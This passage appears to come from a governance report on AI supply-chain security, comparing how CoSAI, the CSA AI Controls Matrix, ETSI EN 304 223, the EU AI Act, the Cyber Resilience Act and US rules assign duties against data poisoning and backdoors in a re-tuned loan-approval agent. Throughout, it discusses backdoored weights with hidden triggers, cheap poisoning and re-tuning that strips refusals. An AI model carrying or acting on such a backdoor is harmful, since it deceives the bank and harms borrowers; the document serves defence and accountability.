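| Model provider: training and supply of the model | Not applicable | Model evaluation | Shared | Customer-owned |

"Shared" means that both sides have defined, complementary obligations. It fills 11 of the 20 cells, which is a lot for a framework based on having one accountable party. The half of the matrix that covers the service provider is worse, because every cell reads "Provider-managed", even in the seven cases where the customer has full accountability. CoSAI defines that term as the provider owning and operating the layer, so under the matrix, a company that rents bare machines and its cloud company would both own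 all five layers.

The appendix is clearer. For rented machines, it makes the customer responsible for the operating system, the software that serves the model, the guardrails (limits on what the model may take in or put out) and the monitoring. The cloud company is responsible for the computers, storage and networks. Anyone using the framework should work from the appendix's longer tables and ignore the matrix.

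Even the appendix breaks the rule, since its list of evidence names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. For agents that work with little supervision, the supplier of the agent platform shares accountability with the application developer. This would apply to the loan agent if it could approve loans without a person involved.

CoSAI applies the rule best in its example of a prompt injection that makes a chatbot leak customer records. It splits "preventing prompt injection", which would have had four owners, into smaller tasks with one owner each. The model provider is accountable for the model's resistance to planted instructions and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform company is accountable for keeping its customers' systems separate, and the application developer for filters and data access controls. The deploying organisation is accountable for deciding which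 data the chatbot can access.

CoSAI (2026) lists the technology companies Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among its contributors. In the framework's 17 rows of detailed assignments, the deploying organisation is accountable for seven, the model or AI service provider for five, the application developer for four and the cloud platform for one. Suppliers of agent platforms are accountable for none, and data suppliers don't have a column.

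The number of rows doesn't measure how hard the tasks are, and four of the deployer's seven tasks concern its staff's use of outside AI tools. Still, companies that sell platforms and agent tools are given relatively little responsibility. Model providers are given more, even though Meta and Anthropic both make models, so self-interest can't explain the whole pattern.

### Applying the framework to a re-tuned model

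In the framework's row for "model fine-tuning and customization", the model provider is accountable, the application developer is responsible for the work, and everyone else provides support. For the loan model, this doesn't settle who is accountable.

CoSAI counts a company as a model provider if it significantly modifies an existing model for distribution, and as an application developer if it uses a model unchanged or customises it lightly, for example by writing prompts. The company that re-tunes the loan model is therefore a model provider, and so is the company that made the original. The row doesn't distinguish between them.

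If the original provider is accountable, it answers for training done by a company it may never have heard of, on loan files it has never seen. It makes more sense to hold the modifier accountable. But the row would then list the application developer as the one doing the training, and in the loan case that is the integrator, which never touches the weights.

CoSAI probably had paid services in mind, where an application developer uploads data and the provider runs the training. The row sits in the platform layer, which covers services that customers reach over a network. The assignment makes more sense for these services, because the provider controls the training machines and keeps the weights. But the provider would still be responsible for the customer's data, which it can't screen reliably.

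A bank that re-tunes a model for its own use fits neither definition. It doesn't distribute the model, so it isn't a model provider, and it has done more than light customisation, so it isn't an application developer.

Treating each new set of weights as a new product fixes all three problems. The company that last changed the weights is the model provider for the result, whether or not it distributes them. The original company is still responsible for the base model. A merged or converted file also counts as a new product, so the company that merged or converted it becomes its model provider.

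### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix lists security controls and gives guidance on who should carry out each one. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 controls in 18 areas (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Thirteen of the controls concern the security of the model itself.

Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) has five roles: model providers, application providers, cloud service providers, AI customers, and "orchestrated service providers", which run platforms that connect and manage models. It defines model providers as companies that develop, train and distribute "foundational or fine-tuned AI models". This definition clearly covers the loan modifier, so the Matrix avoids some of CoSAI's confusion.

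The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives some controls a clear owner and assigns others to several parties. For instance, only model providers have to harden a model against attack, because this requires access to the weights. But model providers, application providers and platform companies should all compare checksums whenever a model changes hands, and all three and the cloud company should verify its signature.

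The guidance is weakest on data poisoning. All five roles get the same instructions, from vetting data sources to keeping audit logs, but a bank that buys a finished agent has no training data to vet. The instruction to report strange behaviour to the model provider appears even in the guidelines for model providers. Current scanners can't rule out a learned backdoor, although the guidelines say that scanning a model after training ensures that the training data introduced no attack.

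The control for assessing the risks of open models applies to platform companies, application providers and customers, but is "Not Applicable" to model providers. That exemption makes sense only for model providers that train their models from scratch. The loan modifier is a model provider that starts from someone else's open-weight model, so it needs this control most. Another control asks model providers to verify the checksums of models they import, but a checksum doesn't detect a backdoor that was already in the original model.

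The Matrix doesn't fully divide the work, and one of its controls is for each company to draw up a table that lists an owner for every control. A company could use the 247 controls as a checklist of tasks and assign the owners itself.

The Alliance has a stake in a long list because it runs training courses and a registry called STAR, where companies can submit a self-assessment or get certified through an outside audit. The Matrix's questionnaire has 320 questions. A large provider probably has compliance staff to answer them, but a ten-person company that re-tunes models for regional banks may struggle.

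### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary code with 13 principles. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology developed it with the National Cyber Security Centre. According to the UK government, 80% of the 123 responses to its consultation supported the plan, and most responses came from organisations and industry associations. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) based its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) on the code and kept most of the wording. ETSI adopted the standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it.

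Both texts give most of the duties to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or, under contract, for others. Data custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity. One company can belong to several groups. In an example from AI News, a financial firm that re-tunes an open model to detect fraud is both a developer and a system operator.

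The word "adapt" makes clear how to classify a company that modifies a model, and several duties suit such a company well. Under the ETSI standard, developers and operators must assess outside components for AI-specific risks and rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use. Developers must publish checksums for the components they pass on. They must also record where public training data came from, how they got it and how they used it, because people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The standard recommends, but doesn't require, recording at least the source, such as the web address, and the time of collection. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing and add safeguards.

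The standard doesn't divide the work between two developers, though. The loan model's provider and its modifier are both developers with the same duties, and the integrator is probably a third developer. Eleven of the 13 principles apply primarily to both developers and operators, and only the documentation principle names a single group.

The standard requires developers to keep an audit trail of the system's design ("shall") but only recommends that they give it to operators ("should"). The same goes for test findings. A provider could therefore meet every requirement and still leave the bank without the information it needs.

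The UK government says a company that offers or sells models without helping to develop or deploy them is probably outside the scope of its code. A model hub could fit that description, even though only the hub can stop someone from registering an abandoned account name. The European standard doesn't have this exclusion, but none of its roles clearly fits a hub.

The table shows where the loan case's companies would fall under each scheme.

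| Party | CoSAI | Cloud Security Alliance | ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Data provider | No role of its own | Data custodian |
| Provider | Model provider | Model provider | Developer |
| Host | AI platform provider | Cloud or orchestrated service provider | No clear role |
| Modifier | Model provider | Model provider | Developer |
| Integrator | Application developer | Application provider | Developer, and perhaps system operator |
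| Bank | AI system governance and users | AI customer | System operator |

### Four principles for choosing an owner

When the schemes leave a task without a clear owner, the companies need another way to choose one. They could choose the party that controls the component, the one that knows most about it, the one that can prevent the harm most cheaply, or the deployer, which has the final say on using the system.

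The cloud model bases accountability mainly on control. The practical argument for this is strong, because a company can't fix a component it can't change, and holding it accountable would only produce paperwork. But a company can control a model without understanding it. The loan modifier can change any of the 8 billion weights but can't tell which ones hold a backdoor. A provider also loses control of an open-weight model once someone downloads it, so it could argue that it isn't responsible for anything after release, even if its own training data contained the poison.

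Assigning duties by knowledge answers that argument, because the provider still knows what it trained on after the weights have left its servers. But it also rewards ignorance, since a modifier that never asked where its loan files came from would have fewer duties than one that investigated. Many practitioners Widder and Nafus interviewed already thought that preventing harm was someone else's job, and this rule would give their employers a reason not to investigate. The rule works better as a duty to gather information and pass it on, like the requirement to record where public training data came from.

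Lawyers and economists often favour giving responsibility to the party that can prevent harm most cheaply, an idea they associate with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. A check near the start of the chain protects everyone after it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider could screen its web data for $500,000, or $250 for each of the 2,000 companies that re-tune its model. If each company instead spent $5,000 testing for the same problem, they would spend $10 million in total and probably find less.

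In practice, nobody knows these costs well, and each company has a reason to exaggerate its own. The provider would also pay the whole $500,000 while other companies got most of the benefit. A provider that gives its weights away can't recover the money through its prices.

One argument for holding the deployer accountable is that every system in use has one, and the people the system affects know who it is. The deployer can also refuse to use a system it doesn't trust, which gives suppliers a reason to produce evidence that it can be trusted. Courts may take this view too. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The airline lost and had to pay $812.02, according to CoSAI.

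The deployer usually sees the least of the supply chain. A regional bank, for example, can't make a large model provider share its training data. If the bank is responsible for all of the security, the other companies have less reason to be careful. The Air Canada case concerned what the airline owed its customer and did not settle how a deployer and its suppliers should divide security work.

Reed and colleagues proposed similar criteria without saying how to weigh them. For security tasks, it makes sense to apply the principles in order, starting with control, because the accountable party has to be able to change the result. If several parties could do the task, the one that can do it most cheaply should be accountable for it. A company that knows something the next company needs to know has a separate duty to share it. The deployer decides whether to use the system and accepts any risk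 the others couldn't remove.

### Owners for the loan agent

The table applies this order to the loan case, assuming that the integrator converts the weights to a smaller format and the bank runs the agent on its own servers.

| Task | Accountable party | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the base model's training data and record its sources | Provider | Only the provider holds the data |
| Publish the base model's checksum, training stages and test results | Provider | It has the original file and the earlier checkpoints |
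| Protect authors' accounts and refuse to reissue old names | Host | It alone controls registration |
| Control who can edit the loan files before delivery | Data supplier | The files are on its systems |
| Choose the base model, verify the file and rerun the provider's tests | Modifier | It can still pick another model at little cost |
| Screen the final mixture of training data | Modifier | No one else has the whole mixture |
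| Secure the training machines and software packages | Modifier | It runs the training |
| Test the re-tuned weights for lost safeguards and signs of backdoors | Modifier | It made these weights and can retrain them |
| Convert the weights and repeat the tests | Integrator | The conversion creates a new file |
| Limit what the agent can read and do without a person | Integrator | It writes the prompt and connects the tools |
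| Test the assembled agent, including its wrapper and settings | Integrator | It is the first to have all the parts together |
| Secure the servers that run the agent | Bank | It operates them |
| Approve the agent for use, cap its loans and review its decisions | Bank | It can refuse or stop the agent, and it sees the results |

Each company answers to the next one in the chain, and the bank answers to its customers and regulators. The modifier could hire a security firm to test the weights, but it would still have to explain any missing test to the integrator.

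The modifier is accountable for running the agreed tests, reporting failures and withholding a model that fails. It doesn't have to guarantee a perfect result, and it can't promise that the weights contain no backdoor. If the table required that promise, the business would go to careless modifiers, because careful ones would refuse to sign.

CoSAI wants each task to have one accountable party so that tasks don't overlap, but some overlap is useful. If the modifier and the integrator each test for a certain kind of backdoor and each misses 20% of cases, both will miss only 4%, provided their misses are unrelated. The rule still works if each test is a separate task with its own owner. The bank should worry about a single test that two companies each assume the other has run.

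If the bank re-tuned the model itself, it would take over the modifier's security tasks. If the modifier used the provider's paid re-tuning service, the provider would become accountable for the training machines, because it would be running them. The modifier would still be accountable for the loan files and for testing the finished model, since it knows what the model is for.

The provider's rows are the hardest to enforce. A company that gives away its weights may never have agreed to be accountable to anyone who downloads them, and naming it in a table doesn't change that. If it publishes no checksum or test results, the modifier has to either choose another model or justify in writing why it is using this one and tell the integrator what is missing. The table should then show that the task has no owner.

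### Tasks that nobody can perform

Some tasks have no owner because no company in the chain can do them, however willing it is.

- **Proving that the base model has no backdoor.** The provider can search its data and the modifier can try many triggers, but failing to find a backdoor doesn't show that there isn't one.
- **Finding poison that works only in combination.** If an attacker poisoned both the provider's preference data and the modifier's loan files, neither company would have both datasets to test together.
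- **Reviewing the whole chain.** No company in the chain can see every part. An outside examiner could if they all agreed to give it access, so this gap comes from secrecy and cost more than from any technical limit.
- **Recalling every copy of an open-weight model.** The host can remove its listing and the provider can publish a warning, but neither can delete copies that people have already downloaded.

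These gaps belong in the same document as the ownership table, because otherwise each company may assume that another has dealt with them. The ETSI standard requires developers to tell system operators about any security threat the developers can't resolve, with enough detail for the operators to plan for it. In the loan case, the provider would tell the modifier, and the warning would pass through the integrator to the bank.

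The bank then has to decide whether to accept the risk, and it can limit the damage without knowing where a backdoor might be. If the agent can approve up to 20 loans a day, each of up to $10,000, without a person signing off, a backdoor can put at most $200,000 a day into bad loans. If the bank reviews a sample every week and would notice the problem within two reviews, it could lend at most $2.8 million this way over those two weeks. A bank that can't afford to lose that should lower the cap or have a person approve every loan.

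## Working out which legal duties follow a modification

The companies in the loan case can divide most of the security work by agreement, but the law gives some of them duties they never agreed to. Those duties depend partly on what a company changed, and laws differ in how they measure a change. Suppose the bank lends to people in the EU. Under the EU's AI Act, re-tuning the loan model almost certainly doesn't make the company that does it a provider of the model, but a much smaller change to the finished agent could make the bank the provider of a high-risk AI system, with far heavier duties.

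### Becoming the provider of a model

The AI Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks and fit into many different products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic calculation, such as one multiplication.

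For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process each token and the four or so more needed to work out how the weights should change. If the provider trained the 8-billion-parameter loan model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the model is general-purpose. A smaller model can use more compute than a larger one if it is trained on enough tokens. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters is above the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters is below it.

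A company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risks posed by the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used for the original model.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
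| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third line | 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Re-tuning on the loan files | 6 × 8 billion × 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The re-tuning is 500,000 times below the threshold. The modifier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to cross it. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, but an error of that size would not change the result, and neither would training on the loan files three times instead of once.

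If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original training took and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the usual threshold with a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. The loan re-tuning is still about 70,000 times below the lower of these. For this model, the fallback is about a seventh of the threshold based on actual training compute, so a company planning a very large training run has a reason to find out the original figure.

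The compute figure is only a guide, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats the significant change as the core test. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. In theory, a short training run that transformed a model's capabilities could make the modifier a provider. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and an online summary it published says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

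The test applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that under an earlier draft, a provider's own later training could have created a new model, while the final version treats that training as part of the same model's lifecycle. When a customer re-tunes a model on the provider's paid service, it may be unclear which of them modified it. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor, which suggests that the provider did.

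A company can also become a model's provider without training anything. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU counts as the model's provider. It would then have to document how the original developer trained the model. The loan integrator should therefore check the base model's licence for this exclusion before anyone calculates compute.

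### What a model provider has to do

A company whose modification exceeds the threshold has limited duties. It must document its own changes, including the new training data, for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the data it used, and if it is outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there. Keeping the model in-house may not avoid these duties, because the Commission counts internal use that affects people's rights as placing a model on the market. For example, a bank that re-tuned a model beyond the threshold to judge its own loan applicants could have these duties.

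None of these duties involves looking for a backdoor. The Act's security duties for models apply only to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has it. Providers of these models must test them against attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect both the models and the hardware they run on. A company that modifies such a model using more than a third of the original training compute takes on the same duties and must notify the Commission.

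The loan model's training compute is about one-fourteenth of the 10²⁵ threshold, so even its original provider doesn't have these security duties unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. If the provider released the weights under a free and open-source licence, it is also exempt from documenting the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training data. A licence doesn't qualify for the exemption if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to get separate permission. The company modifying the loan model can't rely on the Act to find out the provider's training stages or test results.

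### Comparing the compute test with the cost of poisoning

An attacker can do harm with far less compute than the Commission's one-third threshold. Training the loan model on 50 poisoned files of 2,000 tokens each takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, one fifty-millionth of that threshold. The researcher who poisoned an open-weight model for less than $100 can't have come near it either. Ordinary re-tuning can also do harm, without an attacker, by weakening a model's refusals.

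The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a model significantly, which is plausible. It doesn't follow that modifications below the threshold change little, and they often have a significant effect on a model's security.

There is still a good case for the test. Companies can check it with a short calculation, as a European Commission spokesperson argued in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Measuring a change in capabilities directly would require agreed tests, and even trivial changes to the training set-up can shift safety results. The threshold also rises with the size of the model, so it doesn't penalise companies for the size they choose. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and that few modifications may currently cross the threshold, and it says it may change its approach.

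A lower compute threshold would also do little against poisoning. Thousands of small companies would have to document their training data, but an honest modifier that didn't know its dataset was poisoned would describe it as clean, and a dishonest one would lie. The compute test is a reasonable way to decide who writes documentation about a general-purpose model, but it has no bearing on who should check the weights. If the loan modifier tells the integrator that it is "not a provider under the AI Act", it is probably right, but the integrator should still ask for its backdoor tests.

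### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

The rules for high-risk systems matter more in the loan case. A system is the finished product people use, not the model inside it. The Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so these rules cover an agent that judges personal loans, but probably not one that judges only loans to companies.

The integrator is the agent's provider because it develops the agent and sells it under its own name. Before selling it, the integrator must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. The bank is the deployer, so it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also stop using the agent, and tell the provider and the authorities,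 if it has reason to think normal use presents a risk.

Article 25 can transfer the provider's duties to another company. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the amended text of the Act, lists the situations in which this happens:

- A company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
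- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of some other AI system, such as a general chat assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose the provider assessed. This definition has no compute threshold, so a training run 500,000 times too small to matter under the model rules could still be a substantial modification of the agent. After Seth and colleagues re-tuned the credit-risk assistant, it stopped refusing to break fair-lending rules, and a change like that could plainly affect compliance.

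The table applies both tests to changes in the loan case. The last column gives likely outcomes, because much depends on what the integrator's assessment covered.

| Change | New provider of the model? | Provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| The modifier re-tunes the base model before the integrator builds the agent | No | Integrator |
| The bank sells the agent to other lenders under its own brand | No | Bank, unless a contract allocates the duties differently |
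| The bank re-tunes the agent each year on new loan files, within limits the integrator assessed | No | Integrator |
| The bank re-tunes the agent to assess life-insurance customers as well | No | Bank |
| The bank sets up a general chat assistant to rank loan applicants | No | Bank |

### Changes that are hard to classify

Schnurr (2026) discusses less clear-cut cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. A retailer buys a system that an outside vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it for internal promotions, feeds it staff performance data and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is harder to say whether it has done so if it uses the system for more kinds of job, retrains it on the last twelve months of applications, or lowers the score needed to be shortlisted.

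The loan case is much like the shortlist example. The bank could change the agent's approval threshold in a settings menu without changing the weights, and this might affect how the agent treats different groups more than re-tuning would. Schnurr also considers a vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer one. If the loan integrator did this, it would remain the provider but might need a new conformity assessment, even though the agent looked the same to the bank.

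The duties that follow a modification depend heavily on how broadly the provider wrote its original assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act doesn't treat changes as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them. The integrator could plan for yearly re-tuning on the same kind of loan file and set limits on accuracy and bias. A narrow assessment would be easier to complete, but it would leave the bank to deal with each change later. The bank should find out how broad the assessment is before it buys the agent.

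Planning ahead doesn't help when a change in one system affects another. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds. The first vendor recalibrates its score, as its plan allows. The other two systems now receive scores unlike those their vendors tested them on, and one may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Each vendor can show that it made no substantial modification. The same could happen if a credit bureau recalibrated a score that the loan agent reads.

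Schnurr wrote the paper for a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. He warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers, a concern that large suppliers and customers of AI would share. Still, in most of the paper he identifies unclear cases without arguing for how to resolve them. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification, so a company that relies on a generous reading should write down its reasons.

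### The duty to protect a system from poisoning

Article 15 of the Act deals with poisoning most directly. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which targets training data, and model poisoning, which targets "pre-trained components used in training". These categories cover both the modifier's loan files and the base model.

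In the loan case the duty falls on the integrator, which holds neither dataset and can only test the model it receives. Article 15 also specifies no test or acceptable attack success rate. The duty should at least require the integrator to ask where the model came from and to test it, but it can't reasonably require proof that the weights contain no backdoor.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system, here the integrator, and any company that supplies a model for it to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The modifier therefore has a legal duty to help the integrator even though it isn't a provider of the model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, made breaches of this rule punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is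 higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

The rule exempts free and open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models. The provider of the loan model therefore seems to need a written agreement with an integrator it may not know about. It is unclear whether the licence that comes with a download would be enough. This requirement also fits poorly with the same provider's exemption from documenting its model for companies that build on it.

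The amendment also requires a system's original provider to help a company that takes over its duties by supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that ignored such a term and used a general assistant to rank loan applicants would take on all of a provider's duties with no right to the original provider's help.

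### The AI Act's dates after the 2026 amendment

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* stresses that the regulation did not postpone duties that already applied, including those for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
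| General-purpose models released before then | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit and recruitment | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

So in December 2026, Articles 15 and 25 don't yet apply to the loan agent. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had postponed excessive demands on high-risk systems without removing them. For poisoning, at least, the delay could be useful if the standards define an adequate defence. An earlier deadline would have made companies promise a defence that nobody had defined.

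The amendment also clarified a grace period that could affect when companies re-tune. If the integrator lawfully sells its first copy of the agent before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption ends if someone significantly changes the system's design. Re-tuning might count as such a change, so a company could be tempted to delay re-tuning even when it would restore lost safeguards or remove a suspected backdoor. The bank could avoid this by requiring the integrator to meet the high-risk requirements from the start.

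### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of "products with digital elements", which include software that customers install on their own machines. The loan agent would probably count, because the integrator sells it and the bank runs it on its own servers. It is less clear whether weights sold separately would count, because the law defines software as computer code and a file of weights is mostly numbers. The law leaves out most services that run entirely online, unless they are the remote part of a product.

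From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it builds other parties' components into a product, including open-source components that nobody sells, so that those components don't compromise the product's security. In the loan case, the manufacturer is the integrator, and the model is the component it knows least about. The law doesn't list specific checks for a model. A sensible minimum would be to verify the model file, establish who trained the model and on what data, and run security tests on the agent. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also tell whoever maintains it.

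Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents affecting a product's security and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including for products they sold before that date. They report through a single platform to a national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
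|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

A learned backdoor should count as a vulnerability under the law's broad definition, because it is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. If the integrator found the Harbour Lane Holdings trigger in its own tests, it would not have to report an exploited vulnerability, because it would have no evidence that anyone had used the trigger. If the bank then found six approved loans naming Harbour Lane, the integrator could have 24 hours from learning about them to send the early warning. The modifier may be the only company able to explain the backdoor, so the integrator needs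 to know in advance whom to call there.

Developers who publish free software outside commercial activity are not manufacturers under the law. Organisations that support open-source software meant for commercial use, such as foundations, count as "open-source software stewards". They must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and meet some reporting duties, but they cannot be fined. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services is more likely to be acting commercially. If its weights count as software, it could have a manufacturer's full duties.

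Under the Cyber Resilience Act, as under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others can take over the original manufacturer's duties. Those duties cover the part it changed, or the whole product if the change affects the whole product's security. Schnurr notes that the two laws define substantial modification in much the same way. Under draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, whether an update is a substantial modification depends partly on whether it opens new routes for attack or makes known risks more likely or more serious. An update that let the loan agent pay out money without approval would probably count, even if the model's weights hadn't changed.

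The laws also overlap on cybersecurity. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. This could save the integrator from doing the work twice. The bank should still check that the assessment behind the declaration covered poisoned data and weights, because an assessment designed for ordinary software could focus on passwords, encryption and updates.

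### State laws on frontier models in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful models, but their rules for counting compute differ from those in the EU's test for modifiers.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The loan model's total is about 1/140 of the threshold, and the re-tuning adds less than a millionth to that total.

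The wording is less clear about a company that re-tunes someone else's frontier model. If the original developer's compute counted towards the modifier's total, even an hour of re-tuning could bring a company under the law. If only the modifier's own compute counted, almost no modifier would reach the threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small modifier would avoid most of them under either reading. Those large developers must publish, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or theft. That could help prevent someone from swapping a checkpoint, but it wouldn't reveal poisoned training data.

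New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments meant to bring it close to the California law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so its duties don't yet apply in December 2026. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law, but a court or Congress could block one, so developers should check whether either has done so before relying on these dates.

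Neither law would help the bank much, because both address catastrophic risks from the largest models, and an 8-billion-parameter model that approves bad loans is outside their scope.

### US rules for medical devices and banks

US rules for particular industries are more relevant to re-tuned models. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device manufacturer get advance approval for changes through a "predetermined change control plan". Congress gave the agency this power in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks and benefits. The manufacturer can then re-tune the device without a new application, as long as the changes stay within the plan.

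For example, a company that sells software for reading chest scans might plan to retrain it twice a year on scans from new hospitals. It would state in advance which test set it will use, how accurate the new version must be and when it will abandon an update. This resembles the planned changes that the EU's AI Act allows, but the FDA reviews the plan before the company can follow it. Under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including the loan agent, assess their own compliance.

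An FDA plan covers the manufacturer's changes to its own device. It would not authorise a hospital or another company to re-tune the model and sell the result. It protects against poisoning only if the manufacturer writes suitable tests into it.

In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told US banks to apply their usual controls to models bought from vendors. A bank should ask for evidence of how the vendor built and tested the model, check that it works for the bank's own customers, and document and justify any customisation. It should also plan for losing access to the vendor or the model. The supervisors accepted that a vendor might keep some details secret, and expected banks to rely more on testing the model's results in that case.

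This suits the loan case well, although the supervisors had statistical models in mind. A bank can compare a traditional credit score with what borrowers actually repaid, and errors will show up over thousands of loans. A backdoor that affects only a handful of applications would barely change the results. Supervisors have been reviewing the 2011 guidance, so a bank should check which version is current and whether it covers generative models.

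The federal banking agencies' joint 2023 guidance on outside suppliers is broader and applies whether or not something counts as a model. It states that using a third party doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and lawfully. The agencies expect banks to investigate a supplier before signing, consider its subcontractors, and keep monitoring it afterwards. An American bank in the loan case would therefore have to ask the integrator about the modifier and the base model, even though no US rule requires the modifier to answer.

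## Recording and signing what each party did

Four kinds of record can help a bank check what its integrator says about the modifier and the base model. A cryptographic hash identifies a file, a digital signature identifies who released it, an attestation describes how someone made it, and an AI bill of materials lists what went into it. Together they can show at which hand-over a file changed, but few public models come with enough records for that. None of them shows that the training data was clean.

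### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that's very hard to forge. The widely used SHA-256 function gives a 64-character value for a file of any size. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the value starts with d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes the start to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 value, so an attacker can't adjust a poisoned model until its hash matches the original's.

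A hash doesn't identify who calculated it. Someone who takes over the provider's page on a model hub can replace both the model and the hash next to it.

A digital signature deals with this problem. The provider keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to turn the model's hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

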